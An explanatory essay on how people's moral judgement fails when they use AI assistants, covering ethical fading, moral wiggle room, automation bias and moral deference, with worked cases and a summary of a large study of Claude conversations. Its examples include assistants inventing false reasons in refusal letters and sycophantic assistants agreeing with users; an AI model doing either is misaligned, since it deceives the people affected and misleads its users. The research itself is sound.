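# Where moral judgement fails in everyday use of AI, and how to find the failure points

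## What moral judgement involves and what AI assistance changes

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks like sending messages or sorting applications. Much of this work affects other people, so it raises ordinary moral questions, such as whether a statement is honest, whether a ranking is fair, or who a shortcut harms. Moral judgement means noticing such a question and working out what ought to be done about it. A failure point is a step in using an AI system where a person predictably fails to make a moral judgement, makes a distorted one, or doesn't act on the one they made. Psychologists, economists and researchers who study how people work with machines had described most of the human weaknesses involved before AI assistants came into use.

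Suppose a manager has to turn down a job applicant because his department has lost the funding for the post, which he would rather not mention yet. He asks an AI assistant for a kind but firm refusal. The draft is polite and well organised, but the reason it gives, that the panel preferred a candidate with more experience, is invented. The manager corrects the date and approves the letter. The applicant believes the letter and may spend a year gaining experience she already had enough of.

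His judgement could have failed in several places. Perhaps he read for tone and didn't notice that the sentence about experience made a factual claim. Perhaps he noticed and wondered about it, but took the smooth wording as a sign that employers normally put things this way. Or perhaps he concluded that the sentence was a lie and sent it anyway, because a truthful version meant calling the finance office and it was nearly six o'clock. If the applicant finds out and complains, the manager may reply that the software wrote it. The letter looks the same in each case, but the remedies are very different. Highlighting every factual claim in a draft would help a manager who overlooked the sentence, but not one who noticed it and still sent the letter.

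### From Rest's four components to four stages

In the early 1980s the American psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components. Moral sensitivity is the ability to see who stands to gain or lose in a situation and what courses of action are open. Moral judgement, in Rest's narrow use of the term, is deciding which of those courses is right. Moral motivation is giving moral values priority over others, such as career or comfort, and moral character is having the strength and skill to carry out the decision. Narvaez (2017) treats the components as skills in which people can move from novice to expert. An expert in sensitivity reads a situation quickly and accurately and sees what part to play in it, while an expert in judgement has many tools for solving moral problems.

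Researchers have studied these skills very unevenly. In NASPA's *Why Use the Four Component Model to Examine Moral Character Development*, a conversation published by an American association for student affairs staff, one speaker says research on moral reasoning dominates partly because there is a convenient questionnaire for it, the Defining Issues Test, which thousands of studies have used. In such a questionnaire, people read a dilemma and reason about it. The manager had only a letter to check, with no dilemma set out for him, and a high score on moral reasoning would not have shown whether he would spot the false sentence.

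Four stages, adapted from Rest, help locate what went wrong: noticing the moral problem, judging it, acting on the judgement, and answering for the result. Noticing corresponds to Rest's sensitivity and judging to his judgement. Acting combines his motivation and character, because an observer in a workplace can seldom tell them apart; in both cases, a person knew what was right and did something else. Answering for the result is added here because Rest's components end with the action. This stage matters more when a tool has done part of the work, because somebody still owes the applicant an explanation and a correction, and a manager who attributes the lie to the software will probably offer neither.

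Independent work on negotiation also supports treating the aftermath as a stage with its own weaknesses. In *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) describe how, before a negotiation, people expect to behave well. During it, they ask what makes sense for them at that moment, and afterwards they remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was.

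Rest's claim that the components are distinct is a hypothesis. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested it on 385 dental students in five cohorts, using a separate measure for each component. These included transcribed responses for sensitivity, and scores from before and after the course for judgement and motivation. An investigator of AI use can also measure the stages separately, without deciding whether they rest on separate faculties of the mind.

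### Weaknesses known before AI assistants

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, named the process in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision as they focus on other concerns, such as a target or a deadline. They apply no moral standard because the decision does not look like a moral one. Robert Prentice of the University of Texas at Austin gives the example of an internal auditor whose boss asks for some earnings figures to be massaged in the same week that the company is choosing whom to lay off. The auditor thinks about keeping the job and loses sight of whether the accounts are honest. Tenbrunsel and Messick hold that self-deception drives the process and that four things contribute to it: euphemisms, a slippery slope of small steps, mistakes about causes, and a self-centred view of the situation. They expected ethics training that ignores these to have little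 effect.

How a person frames a task can affect how they behave. Rees and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less generous in a game labelled "Wall Street" than in one labelled "community", although the payoffs were identical. In another experiment, negotiators who faced a loss lied and gathered insider information more often than those who faced a gain, but only when they were short of time. A manager who asks for a draft to be "warmer" has likewise framed the letter as a matter of style. Fading is for the most part an explanation that Rees and colleagues propose for results like these. They acknowledge that others had interpreted some of the same findings as deliberate calculation, and conduct alone does not show what a person had stopped considering.

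The main example from Rees and colleagues shows the difficulty. They ask the reader to recommend one of four investment funds, and most people pick the one with excellent returns and hardly any volatility. Its figures are modelled on those of a fund that fed money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and such a record is impossible over a long period. Rees and colleagues treat the choice as an example of fading. Yet a trader they quote had noticed the problem and avoided thinking about it. He recalls that everyone knew the steady gains could not be real and was curious about them, but "you'd stop yourself from wondering."

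Turning away like this is close to what economists call moral wiggle room, which is uncertainty that lets people act selfishly while still seeing themselves as decent. Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013) gives the example of a frequent flyer who avoids figures on the emissions from his flights but likes to hear that aircraft are becoming more efficient. The term comes from an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. One participant chose between actions A and B, which set the payments to himself and a stranger. In the basic game, which used the payments in version 1 below, 74% of the choosers gave up a dollar to pick B, the equal split.

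| Action | Version 1: chooser / stranger | Version 2: chooser / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The experimenters then told other choosers that the two versions were equally likely and that a free click would reveal which one applied. A chooser's own payment was the same in both versions, so clicking could only reveal how the choice would affect someone else. About 44% did not click, and 86% of them took A. Of those who clicked and learned they were in version 1, only 25% took A.

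The finding has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this type; 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points.

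The interpretation of this result is less settled. Dana and his co-authors concluded that many people's preference for fairness is illusory. Spiekermann, drawing on work with Arne Weiss, suggests that some participants sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they are unsure how their choices affect others. He replies, in substance, that well-meaning people have a duty to find out a relevant fact when it is easy to find and would lead them to act better.

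People can also adjust their beliefs about which rule applies to suit themselves. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which one player could propose an equal split of $10, an $8 to $2 split in his own favour, or a coin toss between the two. Of the proposers, 81% called the coin toss fair, compared with 51% of the recipients. An AI assistant could make this kind of adjustment easier, because it can supply a respectable argument for the more lenient rule on request.

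The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with intact moral standards can do harm without reproaching themselves. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), he argues that people normally restrain themselves because they anticipate their own condemnation, but that this restraint works only when something activates it. He calls the ways people switch it off moral disengagement. They may redescribe the conduct, obscure their own part in it, play down the harm, or blame the victim. For example, one government agency fired people and called it a "career alternative enhancement". Bandura also lists the use of passive sentences that leave out who acted, and the division of work into small tasks that look harmless on their own, so that workers focus on the details of their job and lose sight of its meaning.

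Bandura distinguishes a sense of duty towards superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. The two are easy to confuse in an office. The manager may have a strong sense of duty, since he met the deadline, fixed the date and kept the tone courteous. Many of Bandura's cases concern war and atrocity, and much of his experimental support comes from laboratory studies such as Stanley Milgram's, in which people wrongly believed they were giving others painful shocks. Applying his work to a dishonest letter is therefore an analogy, but his everyday examples make it a reasonable one.

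Research in another field describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A writer who trusts a spellchecker may accept a bad correction (an error of commission) or assume that a page without red underlining has no mistakes (an error of omission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports both kinds of error in its review of studies of automated systems and decision aids. The bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. The review also reports complacency, or slack monitoring, when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and practice alone does not overcome it. These findings suggest that the usual safeguard of putting a trained employee at the end of the process is weaker than it sounds. However, the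 review predates AI assistants, and a wrong instrument reading differs from an unkind or dishonest sentence. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether people miss moral flaws at a similar rate.

### Adviser, delegate, producer

An AI system can play three roles, and each can weaken a different stage. As an adviser, it offers a view on what to do, for instance when the manager asks whether he has to give the applicant the real reason. He has already noticed the question, but he may accept the system's answer instead of reasoning for himself, so the stage at risk is judging.

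As a delegate, the system acts on behalf of a person, called the principal. If the manager tells it to turn down all the remaining applicants and keep them from complaining, he has set a goal but left the system to choose the means. He is less likely to act well, because he may ask for conduct that he would avoid in person, and less likely to answer for the result, because he can say that he never requested a lie. He may also never see the individual letters, so nothing would prompt him to notice a lie in them.

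When a person reviews work the system produced, noticing is the stage most at risk. Someone who writes a refusal by hand has to come up with a reason, and then knows whether it is true. A reviewer reads the reason in a finished text, among a dozen other sentences that are fine. Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, written for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, observes that nobody can solve an ethical problem without first noticing it. He adds that AI could point out ethical issues and train people's attention. If an assistant had flagged the sentence about experience as unsupported, the manager would have been more likely to catch it than if he had worked alone.

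An AI system can play all three roles in a single ten-minute conversation, so an investigator can't judge the risk well from the product's name. The investigator has to ask what the system was doing for the person at the moment in question.

### Attention, convenience and delegation

Complaints about over-reliance on AI tend to merge three effects. In an attention effect, the person does not look. In a convenience effect, the person knows he could check but does not make the effort. In a delegation effect, having something else perform the act changes what the person will allow, even when he sees the problem and avoiding it would take no extra effort. For example, people cheat more when they hand a task over through certain AI interfaces.

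We can tell the three causes apart by changing one circumstance at a time. If the manager corrects the letter as soon as someone marks the false sentence, he had not been paying attention. If the mark makes no difference but he corrects the letter when given the true reason as a ready-made alternative, the effort had put him off. If he leaves the sentence in a draft he has read closely, yet would refuse to type it himself, delegation is the likely cause. The remedy for inattention is a lighter workload or a better display; for effort, an easier check; and for delegation, requiring him to state the reason in his own words.

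People who seem to skip checking for convenience may have another motive, though. In the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, clicking was free and the choosers knew they could do it, so neither effort nor inattention is a good explanation for the 44% who didn't. Not knowing suited them, so a firm that made checking easier for such people would see little improvement. The effects can also reinforce one another over time. Green fears moral deskilling, a loss of skill at moral decisions through lack of practice, which would leave people who had long skipped checking less able to see what needed it.

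Evidence about AI is much thinner than evidence about the older weaknesses. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers, of which 21 dealt with AI, and it describes the erosion of higher-order thinking by AI as a hypothesis. The search ended in August 2025 and covered only harms, so the count leaves out newer studies and evidence of benefits. The review also found that the AI studies relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, which are especially weak evidence about moral failures because people remember their conduct as better than it was, and a manager who never saw the false sentence cannot report having missed it.

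## Deciding what counts as a failure of moral judgement

The refusal letter is an easy case because it contained a lie that hardly anyone would defend. Much of what people bring to an AI assistant is harder to assess. Suppose an investigator asks forty employees what they think of a disputed expenses claim, before and after they consult an assistant, and twelve change their minds. The twelve may have given in to a confident answer or learned something they should have thought of themselves. An investigator who reads the answers before deciding how to tell these apart will be tempted to call a change a failure when the new verdict looks wrong and progress when it looks right.

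A changed verdict can be an improvement. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, the wealthier family, to pay more towards the wedding. The couple have little money and will have to cover any shortfall themselves, so it suits them to think the request is fair. They ask a friend who has nothing to gain. If she tells them it is unfair and they believe her, they have probably moved closer to the truth.

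The investigator therefore needs a standard of failure before collecting data. Four are available: whether conduct breaks an agreed norm, whether it fits the person's own values, whether the verdict responds to the facts, and whether the person made a judgement at all.

### Agreed norms and personal values

By the simplest standard, a failure is a breach of a norm that nobody in the setting disputes, such as the rule against lying for money. The die-roll task, in which experimenters pay people according to the number they report, uses this standard. Such agreement is easy to overlook amid moral controversy. Howell (2012) points out in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that almost nobody thinks it acceptable to torture people for fun, although followers of Kant and people who judge acts by their consequences may give different reasons. An investigator can apply this standard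 without a moral theory or access to anyone's thoughts.

Unfortunately, the norm standard covers very little. People can accept a norm and still be unsure whether a case falls under it. In another of Sliwa's examples, a girl's friends play pranks on a new classmate. The girl knows that bullying is wrong but can't tell whether this is bullying or teasing. An investigator can look for such doubts by asking people who do the same job to judge the cases without AI, and dropping any they disagree on. But this removes many of the questions people most want advice on. The norm standard also doesn't test how a person reached a decision. A user who follows good AI advice passes, and so does one who follows careless advice that happens to be right.

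Where people's values differ, an investigator can compare each person's actions with what that person would endorse on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard of this kind to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values, meaning her lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In a hypothetical example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her values even though she understood the facts and knew what mattered to her.

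The endorsement standard can expose losses that an outsider would miss. Some users in the study sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But regret is an unreliable sign, because some people may regret an honest message that ended badly, and others never think again about what they sent. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't observe users' values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it had happened. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, so satisfaction at the time is a poor substitute for reflection. Later recall is also biased, so it is safer to record people's values beforehand and ask them about the conduct some days later.

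Judging failure by what users would disown doesn't work if their values are bad, even if they reflect carefully. A landlord might see nothing wrong in turning away tenants with foreign names and use an AI assistant to write the refusals. By this standard he hasn't failed, because he has done nothing he would disown. Most users don't fail by following good advice that fits their values, but the landlord would fail by following good advice unless he came to endorse it.

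### Facts that should change the verdict

An investigator can also change a morally relevant fact and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a shop's AI system recommends refusing a refund because the customer applied two days late, and the clerk agrees. In a second version, the customer was in hospital when the deadline passed. Clerks who disagree about how strict the shop should be will mostly accept that the hospital stay matters. If they refuse the refund just as often when they know about the stay, it hasn't affected their judgement.

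This comparison needs a control, because people who answer at random also change their verdicts. The control is to change something irrelevant, such as the customer's surname or the order of the arguments, which should leave the verdict the same. The direction of a change also matters. A recruiter who marks an applicant down on learning that she is pregnant has responded to a fact, but in the wrong way. People who see both versions may guess the purpose, so it is better to give each version to a separate group chosen at random, although the results will then describe the groups and not any individual clerk.

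The sensitivity standard does not cover what happens after the judgement. A clerk may see that the hospital stay matters and still refuse the refund. An investigator also cannot tell from one correct decision whether a user who follows good advice has judged well. If he would have followed the same recommendation whatever the customer's excuse, he was right by luck. But if he gives the assistant the new fact and gets a new answer, he and the assistant have responded to it together, even if he could not have done so alone. Participants should therefore keep the assistant during the test if the study measures the results of normal work, and work without it if the study measures their own ability.

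### Judging for oneself

Under the most demanding standard, a person who reaches a verdict without using any judgement of their own has failed, even if the verdict is right. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Alison Hills explains why someone might hold this view. Pure moral testimony is a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". A person who believes the claim only because someone else does is showing moral deference. They may gain knowledge this way, but they lack what Hills calls moral understanding, a grasp of why the claim is true.

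She defines that grasp as a set of six abilities. Suppose a clerk understands why the customer in hospital should get her refund. He can follow someone else's explanation and give one in his own words. He can infer from the hospital stay that the refund is due, and he can identify the stay as the reason if he knows only that the refund is due. He can also make both inferences in a similar case, such as when a customer missed the deadline because of a funeral. A test that changes the facts will detect some of these abilities, but it won't show whether the clerk can explain why the refund is due.

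Hills thinks understanding is valuable partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly and partly because it matters to the moral worth of their actions. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, so in her view his action lacks moral worth. A user who follows good AI advice is in the same position unless he uses his own understanding to examine the advice and accept it on its merits.

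An investigator cannot tell the two apart by whether a user agrees with the advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues separated an adviser's decision from its reasons. For example, an AI adviser might recommend turning down a promotion because being present for one's children matters, or because saying no now leaves one free for a bigger offer later. The 121 participants each considered eight everyday dilemmas. In 40% of their choices, they preferred to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, more often than they preferred either alternative. The researchers used a questionnaire to infer what each participant's values favoured, and did not test whether people adopted the advisers' reasons. Still, the design shows why an investigator should record a user's reasons separately from the verdict.

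### The dispute over moral deference

Sliwa sees nothing generally wrong with relying on other people's moral judgement. Someone may do so because she knows that self-interest is distorting her view, or that a friend is better at seeing a particular kind of wrong. A woman who can't tell when her emails sound rude does well to trust a friend who can, and may learn to recognise the rudeness herself. Hills recounts a similar example from the philosopher Karen Jones, about a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is poor at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

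One reply is that good advice should only guide a person's own reflection. Sliwa answers that a biased person should perhaps avoid more reflection, since it lets them argue their way back to the convenient conclusion.

She gives other explanations for the cases that make deference look bad. A man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. His ignorance is disturbing, but since he doesn't know the answer, he is right to ask. Another case is a woman who accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The problem is that thoughtful people disagree about it, and another sensible friend might have told her the opposite. A daughter who always consults her mother on hard decisions, so that she can blame her mother if they turn out badly, is wrong to avoid responsibility.

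David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes obligatory. He traces the remaining unease about deference to the emotions connected with moral judgement. Roughly, we want people to care about the suffering or unfairness itself, but someone who acts on an expert's word may care only about avoiding whatever is wrong.

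The two sides differ less over what people should do than over what is ideal. Hills accepts that children, and adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement, should often defer. She concludes that deference is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. Howell also sees something wrong with deference, but grants that a person who can't easily find the answer alone should perhaps almost always defer. He thinks the fault lies in the person rather than the act. As Hills summarises his view, a judgement taken from someone else may be unconnected to the person's feelings, motives and other beliefs.

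Sliwa's view implies that someone who follows good advice from a reliable source has done nothing wrong, while Hills's implies that he has acted rightly but fallen short of an ideal. Neither view justifies counting this as a workplace error. An investigator can still use the own-judgement standard to measure an ability that people may want to keep.

That ability is hard to score. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that a list of skills in giving and following explanations is too narrow because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone with experience of bullying may recognise it at once but explain it badly. A user who fluently repeats an AI system's explanation can still fail to recognise the next case.

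Whether deference is defensible also depends on the adviser. The couple's friend was useful because she had no stake in the wedding. A sycophantic assistant leans towards the answer its user wants, so it protects the user much less from self-interest. On a disputed question, a different assistant might also have given the opposite verdict, the same problem the woman asking about meat faced.

Some roles may require a person to judge even when the machine is reliable. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) discusses high-stakes decisions by people with special duties, such as judges and doctors. She argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a judge who appreciates what the sentence will mean for the defendant and takes responsibility for it. In her view, a judge who merely reports an AI system's sentence fails the defendant, even if human experts would have chosen the same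 sentence. Having a person sign off may not be enough, because that person will be under pressure to go along with the system. Her argument is about respect and doesn't show that such sentences turn out worse, and some defendants might prefer a fair machine to an attentive but harsh judge. Susienka leaves it to public debate to decide which decisions should carry a right to a human judgement.

### When reliance hands over a belief

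Most reliance on AI is far less serious than this, and much of it is harmless. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) try to distinguish offloading a task, such as finding information or drafting a message, from offloading a belief. They count a belief as offloaded when a person adopts it at least partly because of the system's output, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so over time and in other situations.

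In one of their examples, a user wants help talking to a partner about the partner's behaviour. If the assistant helps only with the wording, the user offloads only the drafting. But suppose the assistant also describes the partner as inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect him, starts an argument because of it, and lets the belief shape later decisions about the relationship. All three conditions then hold. They would not hold if he had asked the assistant for several explanations of the behaviour and then made up his own mind, an approach Guingrich and colleagues describe as "research this; I'll decide".

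Their definition requires all three conditions, but they later say that a case may already qualify under the first two, and that persistence marks when the belief becomes stable. An investigator has to choose between these readings, because a study that lasts one afternoon can't establish persistence.

A larger difficulty is that the conditions describe where a belief came from and what it does, not whether the person was wrong to adopt it. One of the paper's examples is a newcomer to Cambridge who shops at an expensive supermarket on an AI system's suggestion and gradually comes to seem posh, to himself and to others. He may be overpaying for groceries, but he has wronged nobody. Good teaching can also meet the conditions. Suppose a new manager learns from an assistant why she shouldn't ask job applicants whether they plan to have children, and so she never asks. The assistant caused a lasting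 belief that guides what she does, yet her judgement has improved.

In his account of deference, Howell distinguishes what prompts a belief from what sustains it. Once the manager understands the reasons, she no longer depends on the assistant's word. An investigator could test for this dependence by truthfully telling people that another assistant gives the opposite answer, then asking whether they still hold their view and why. Those who can only cite the original answer are still deferring.

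What people defer about also matters. Howell sees little trouble in relying on someone for the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He is more uneasy when a person asks an adviser to weigh values the person already holds, and most uneasy when the person adopts a new value merely because the adviser endorses it.

These arguments suggest a working line between justified offloading and failure. A person can justifiably rely on an AI system's moral verdict if he has good grounds to think the system reliable on that question, and if informed people don't disagree about the answer. He must also watch for facts that would change the answer, and accept responsibility for how he acts on the verdict. Someone who asks an assistant because he knows he is biased may meet these conditions. He fails if he keeps asking assistants until one gives him permission, or keeps applying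 an old answer after the facts have changed.

### One reference, four standards

Four nursery managers are each writing a reference for a worker who has applied to another nursery. She missed five weeks last winter because of illness. Each manager asks an AI assistant whether to mention the absence, and it advises leaving it out because illness is private and has no bearing on how well she cares for children. In this example, people in the trade agree with that advice. The investigator also prepares a version in which she missed the five weeks because the nursery suspended her for leaving toddlers alone beside a road. Everyone agrees that the new employer should know about that.

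Harris leaves the illness out because the assistant advised it, and a week later he is content with the reference. He has concluded that absences are private, so he would leave out a suspension too. Pryce knows that she still resents the extra shifts she worked that winter, so she trusts the assistant's answer over her own. She can't explain that answer well, but when the absence is a suspension, she asks the assistant again and mentions the suspension. Wood thinks it through and agrees with the advice. She believes that staff should see what she writes about them, but in her hurry she sends the reference without showing it to the worker, and later regrets this. Lenz also thinks carefully, but he mentions the illness because he believes nurseries owe each other complete openness. He stands by that decision, and would have added a warning if there had been a suspension.

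| Manager | Agreed norm | Own values on reflection | Response to changed fact | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Pryce | Passes | Passes | Passes with the assistant | Fails |
| Wood | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Lenz | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Lenz thought carefully before overruling the assistant, yet he is the only manager who revealed the worker's illness. Harris and Pryce sent equally harmless references, but Harris's habit could eventually put children in danger, while Pryce found a sensible way round her own bias. Scoring also needs care, because if the investigator recorded only whether managers mentioned the absence, Lenz would look insensitive to the facts, since he mentions it in both versions.

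The right standard depends on what the investigator can observe and wants to know. Agreed norms suit experiments on what people ask AI systems to do, and audits of finished work, where conduct may be almost the only evidence. Messages to friends or partners often have no agreed right answer, so it makes more sense to find out what people endorse on reflection, using interviews or diaries. The changed-facts standard works well in controlled tests of advice and review, because the investigator can write the cases and nobody has to agree on a complete moral theory. The own-judgement standard fits studies of training and moral deskilling, which are about what people can do without help. It also fits roles in which the decision-maker owes someone a personal judgement. A study that uses more than one standard should report the results for each separately, because a nursery could not work out what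 to fix from a total that combined Harris's failure with Lenz's.

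## Finding the moments of moral choice in real AI use

Once investigators have a standard of failure, they need to know where in the work to apply it. Asking people directly reveals little, because few of them think of their day as a series of moral choices. If the staff of a letting agency are asked when they make moral decisions with their AI assistant, they will probably recall the landlord who wanted to avoid families, but are less likely to mention the sorting they do every morning. Investigators need to go through the work itself to find those choices.

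### Mapping the work step by step

An investigator can map any setting in five moves:

1. List the steps of the work in order. Start before anyone opens the AI system and stop only when the result has reached the last person it affects.
2. Next to each step, write who or what decides. This means whoever could have changed the outcome in practice, who may not be the person named in the manual. Sometimes it is a default setting, or a folder that nobody opens.
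3. Write down who could be harmed, including people who never use the system.
4. Sit beside a user and record what the screen shows at that step, and what takes another click to reach.
5. Complete this sentence with a particular fact: "To see the problem here, the user would have to notice that..."

The last move is the hardest. If the investigator can't complete the sentence, either the step contains no moral choice or he doesn't yet understand the job. If he can complete it but the user had no practical way to learn the fact, the user's attention isn't at fault, so a study that marked people down for missing it would be testing the wrong thing.

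The easiest method is to work backwards from one finished case. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI assistant to sort tenancy applications and draft refusals. A landlord tells Farrow, one of the agents, that she wants "someone reliable". Farrow tells the assistant to favour applicants with steady incomes. The assistant summarises each application in three lines and rates it strong, possible or weak. Farrow invites the strong applicants to view the flat, considers the possible ones if he has viewings left, and has the assistant write to everyone else.

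Odell, a nurse, takes shifts at two hospitals. Her pay varies, but over a year it easily covers the rent. The assistant's summary mentions "irregular income" and places her in the weak group, so Farrow never opens her application. Her refusal letter says the landlord preferred an applicant with a stronger rental history, although nobody compared rental histories. Odell wonders whether her last landlord gave her a bad reference.

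At the sorting step, the words "steady incomes" and the way the assistant applied them determined which group each applicant went into, although Farrow would say that the landlord decides and the landlord would say that the agency does. This could harm anyone who works shifts, and perhaps people who live partly on benefits. Farrow sees three lists of names, with the weak group collapsed at the bottom. To notice that Odell's yearly pay covers the rent, he would have to open her file and add up twelve payslips, and he is unlikely to do that for forty applicants. He had a better chance to prevent the mistake when he typed the instruction, but he thought he was just filling in a box.

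The rest of the map includes an applicant with an old debt, about whom Farrow asks the assistant's opinion.

| Step | Moral question | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Farrow writes the sorting instruction | Does it shut out people who can pay? | He treats it as a matter of wording (noticing) |
| The assistant summarises and sorts | Is each summary fair to the applicant? | He trusts the groups and opens no files (noticing) |
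| Farrow asks about the old debt | Should it still count against her? | He adopts the answer without weighing it (judging) |
| Farrow chooses whom to invite | Does a doubtful case deserve a proper look? | He thinks so, but it is late and he moves on (acting) |
| Farrow approves the refusals | Is the stated reason true? | He reads for tone and misses the invention (noticing) |
| Odell asks why she was turned down | Who owes her a true answer? | He tells her the system scored her low (answering) |

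The last column contains guesses, which the investigator has to test. Farrow might, for example, open every file. But the map helps the investigator decide what to test first. The sorting instruction takes ten seconds to write and affects every applicant for the flat, so it deserves attention before the debt, which affects one. The investigator should also show the map to a few people whom the agency has turned down, because staff can't list harms that nobody has told them about. If the agency changes the assistant or its settings, somebody needs to redo the map.

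### What each kind of evidence can show

The log of Farrow's conversations with the assistant would contain his exact instruction, the draft refusal and any changes he asked for. The investigator could not tell from it whether Farrow rewrote the letter in his email program before sending it, or whether he read it at all. The investigator might not even be able to tell that the letter contained a lie, because the proof that nobody compared rental histories is in the landlord's emails and the unopened files.

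This limits what anyone can achieve by labelling logs. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) includes a scheme that labels users' behaviour in a dialogue as serious illegal conduct, ethical violations, moral dilemmas, social misconduct, potentially harmful habits or harmless talk. An investigator could adapt it to pick out conversations worth reading. But the scheme lists minor exaggerations under ethical violations and dishonesty under social misconduct, so two people might label the same false reason differently. If they saw only Farrow's request for a polite refusal, both would probably label it harmless.

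Interviews can bring out reasons and regrets. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), some users describe chatbots as partners in moral reasoning who help them step back from their first emotional reaction. Others question whether AI systems should shape moral beliefs at all. These accounts are good evidence of what people want from the advice, but weaker evidence that they made better decisions. An interviewer also can't learn from Farrow about a problem he never noticed. If he keeps a diary, he relies less on memory because he writes it the same day, but having to note his moral doubts every evening may lead him to start looking for them.

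Incident records, such as complaints and corrections, are often the best evidence that something went wrong for a real person, but they include only the harm that somebody discovered and thought worth reporting. Odell has no reason to complain because his letter is plausible, so an agency could send hundreds of false refusals without receiving a complaint.

Direct observation fills some of these gaps. An observer can see which files Farrow opens, how long he spends on each letter and what he skips. But Farrow will probably check more carefully when someone is watching, and the observer still can't tell whether he paused over a sentence because he doubted it or because he was distracted.

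These sources work better together. The investigator could take twenty recent refusals, compare each draft with the email that went out and the applicant's file, then ask Farrow about them while he still remembers. The draft and the email show what he changed, the file shows whether the reason given was true, and the conversation may show why he kept it. The applicants' files contain private information, so the agency would have to decide who may read them before the study begins.

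### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Logs are the only one of these sources that researchers can study in very large numbers. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic (which makes Claude), the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales and described what the user and the assistant did. Software grouped similar descriptions and summarised them, so nobody had to read the conversations.

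The first model also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers thought an assistant should not empower such people. The results therefore can't show how often people ask an assistant to do something nasty for them.

Two of the scales concern moral judgement directly. The first, value judgement distortion potential, covers users who let the assistant decide what is right or who is a good person. The rating is mild if a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates and the assistant says yes. It is moderate if a user asks over eight messages whether she was selfish in an argument about her sister's wedding. A single very confident answer about a major decision can also be rated moderate. The rating is severe if users put the assistant's judgement above their own across much of their lives, or ask it dozens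 of times whether they are good people.

The rating is "none" if the assistant helps a user work out their own view or merely agrees with a moral judgement the user has already expressed. The second rule excludes a good deal of sycophancy from the count. For example, if a man says he treated his brother fairly and the assistant agrees, the rating is "none".

The other scale, action distortion potential, covers users who hand over decisions or acts that ought to express their own values, such as a message ending a relationship. In the instructions to the model, a student who submits a science paper written by the assistant gets a rating of none, while one who does the same for an ethics class gets a rating of mild, though both have cheated. The scale measures whether people still speak and act for themselves in matters that involve values, and it isn't meant to detect wrongdoing. Farrow's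 refusals might well get a rating of none, since business letters count only when they are value-laden, and his look routine.

Anthropic gives approximate rates for all the conversations in its summary of the study:

| Rating | Value judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 0.5% of the sample (7,883 conversations) was rated moderate or severe for value judgement, and about 0.9% (13,172) for action. A third scale, for distorted beliefs about facts, had the highest rate of severe ratings, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

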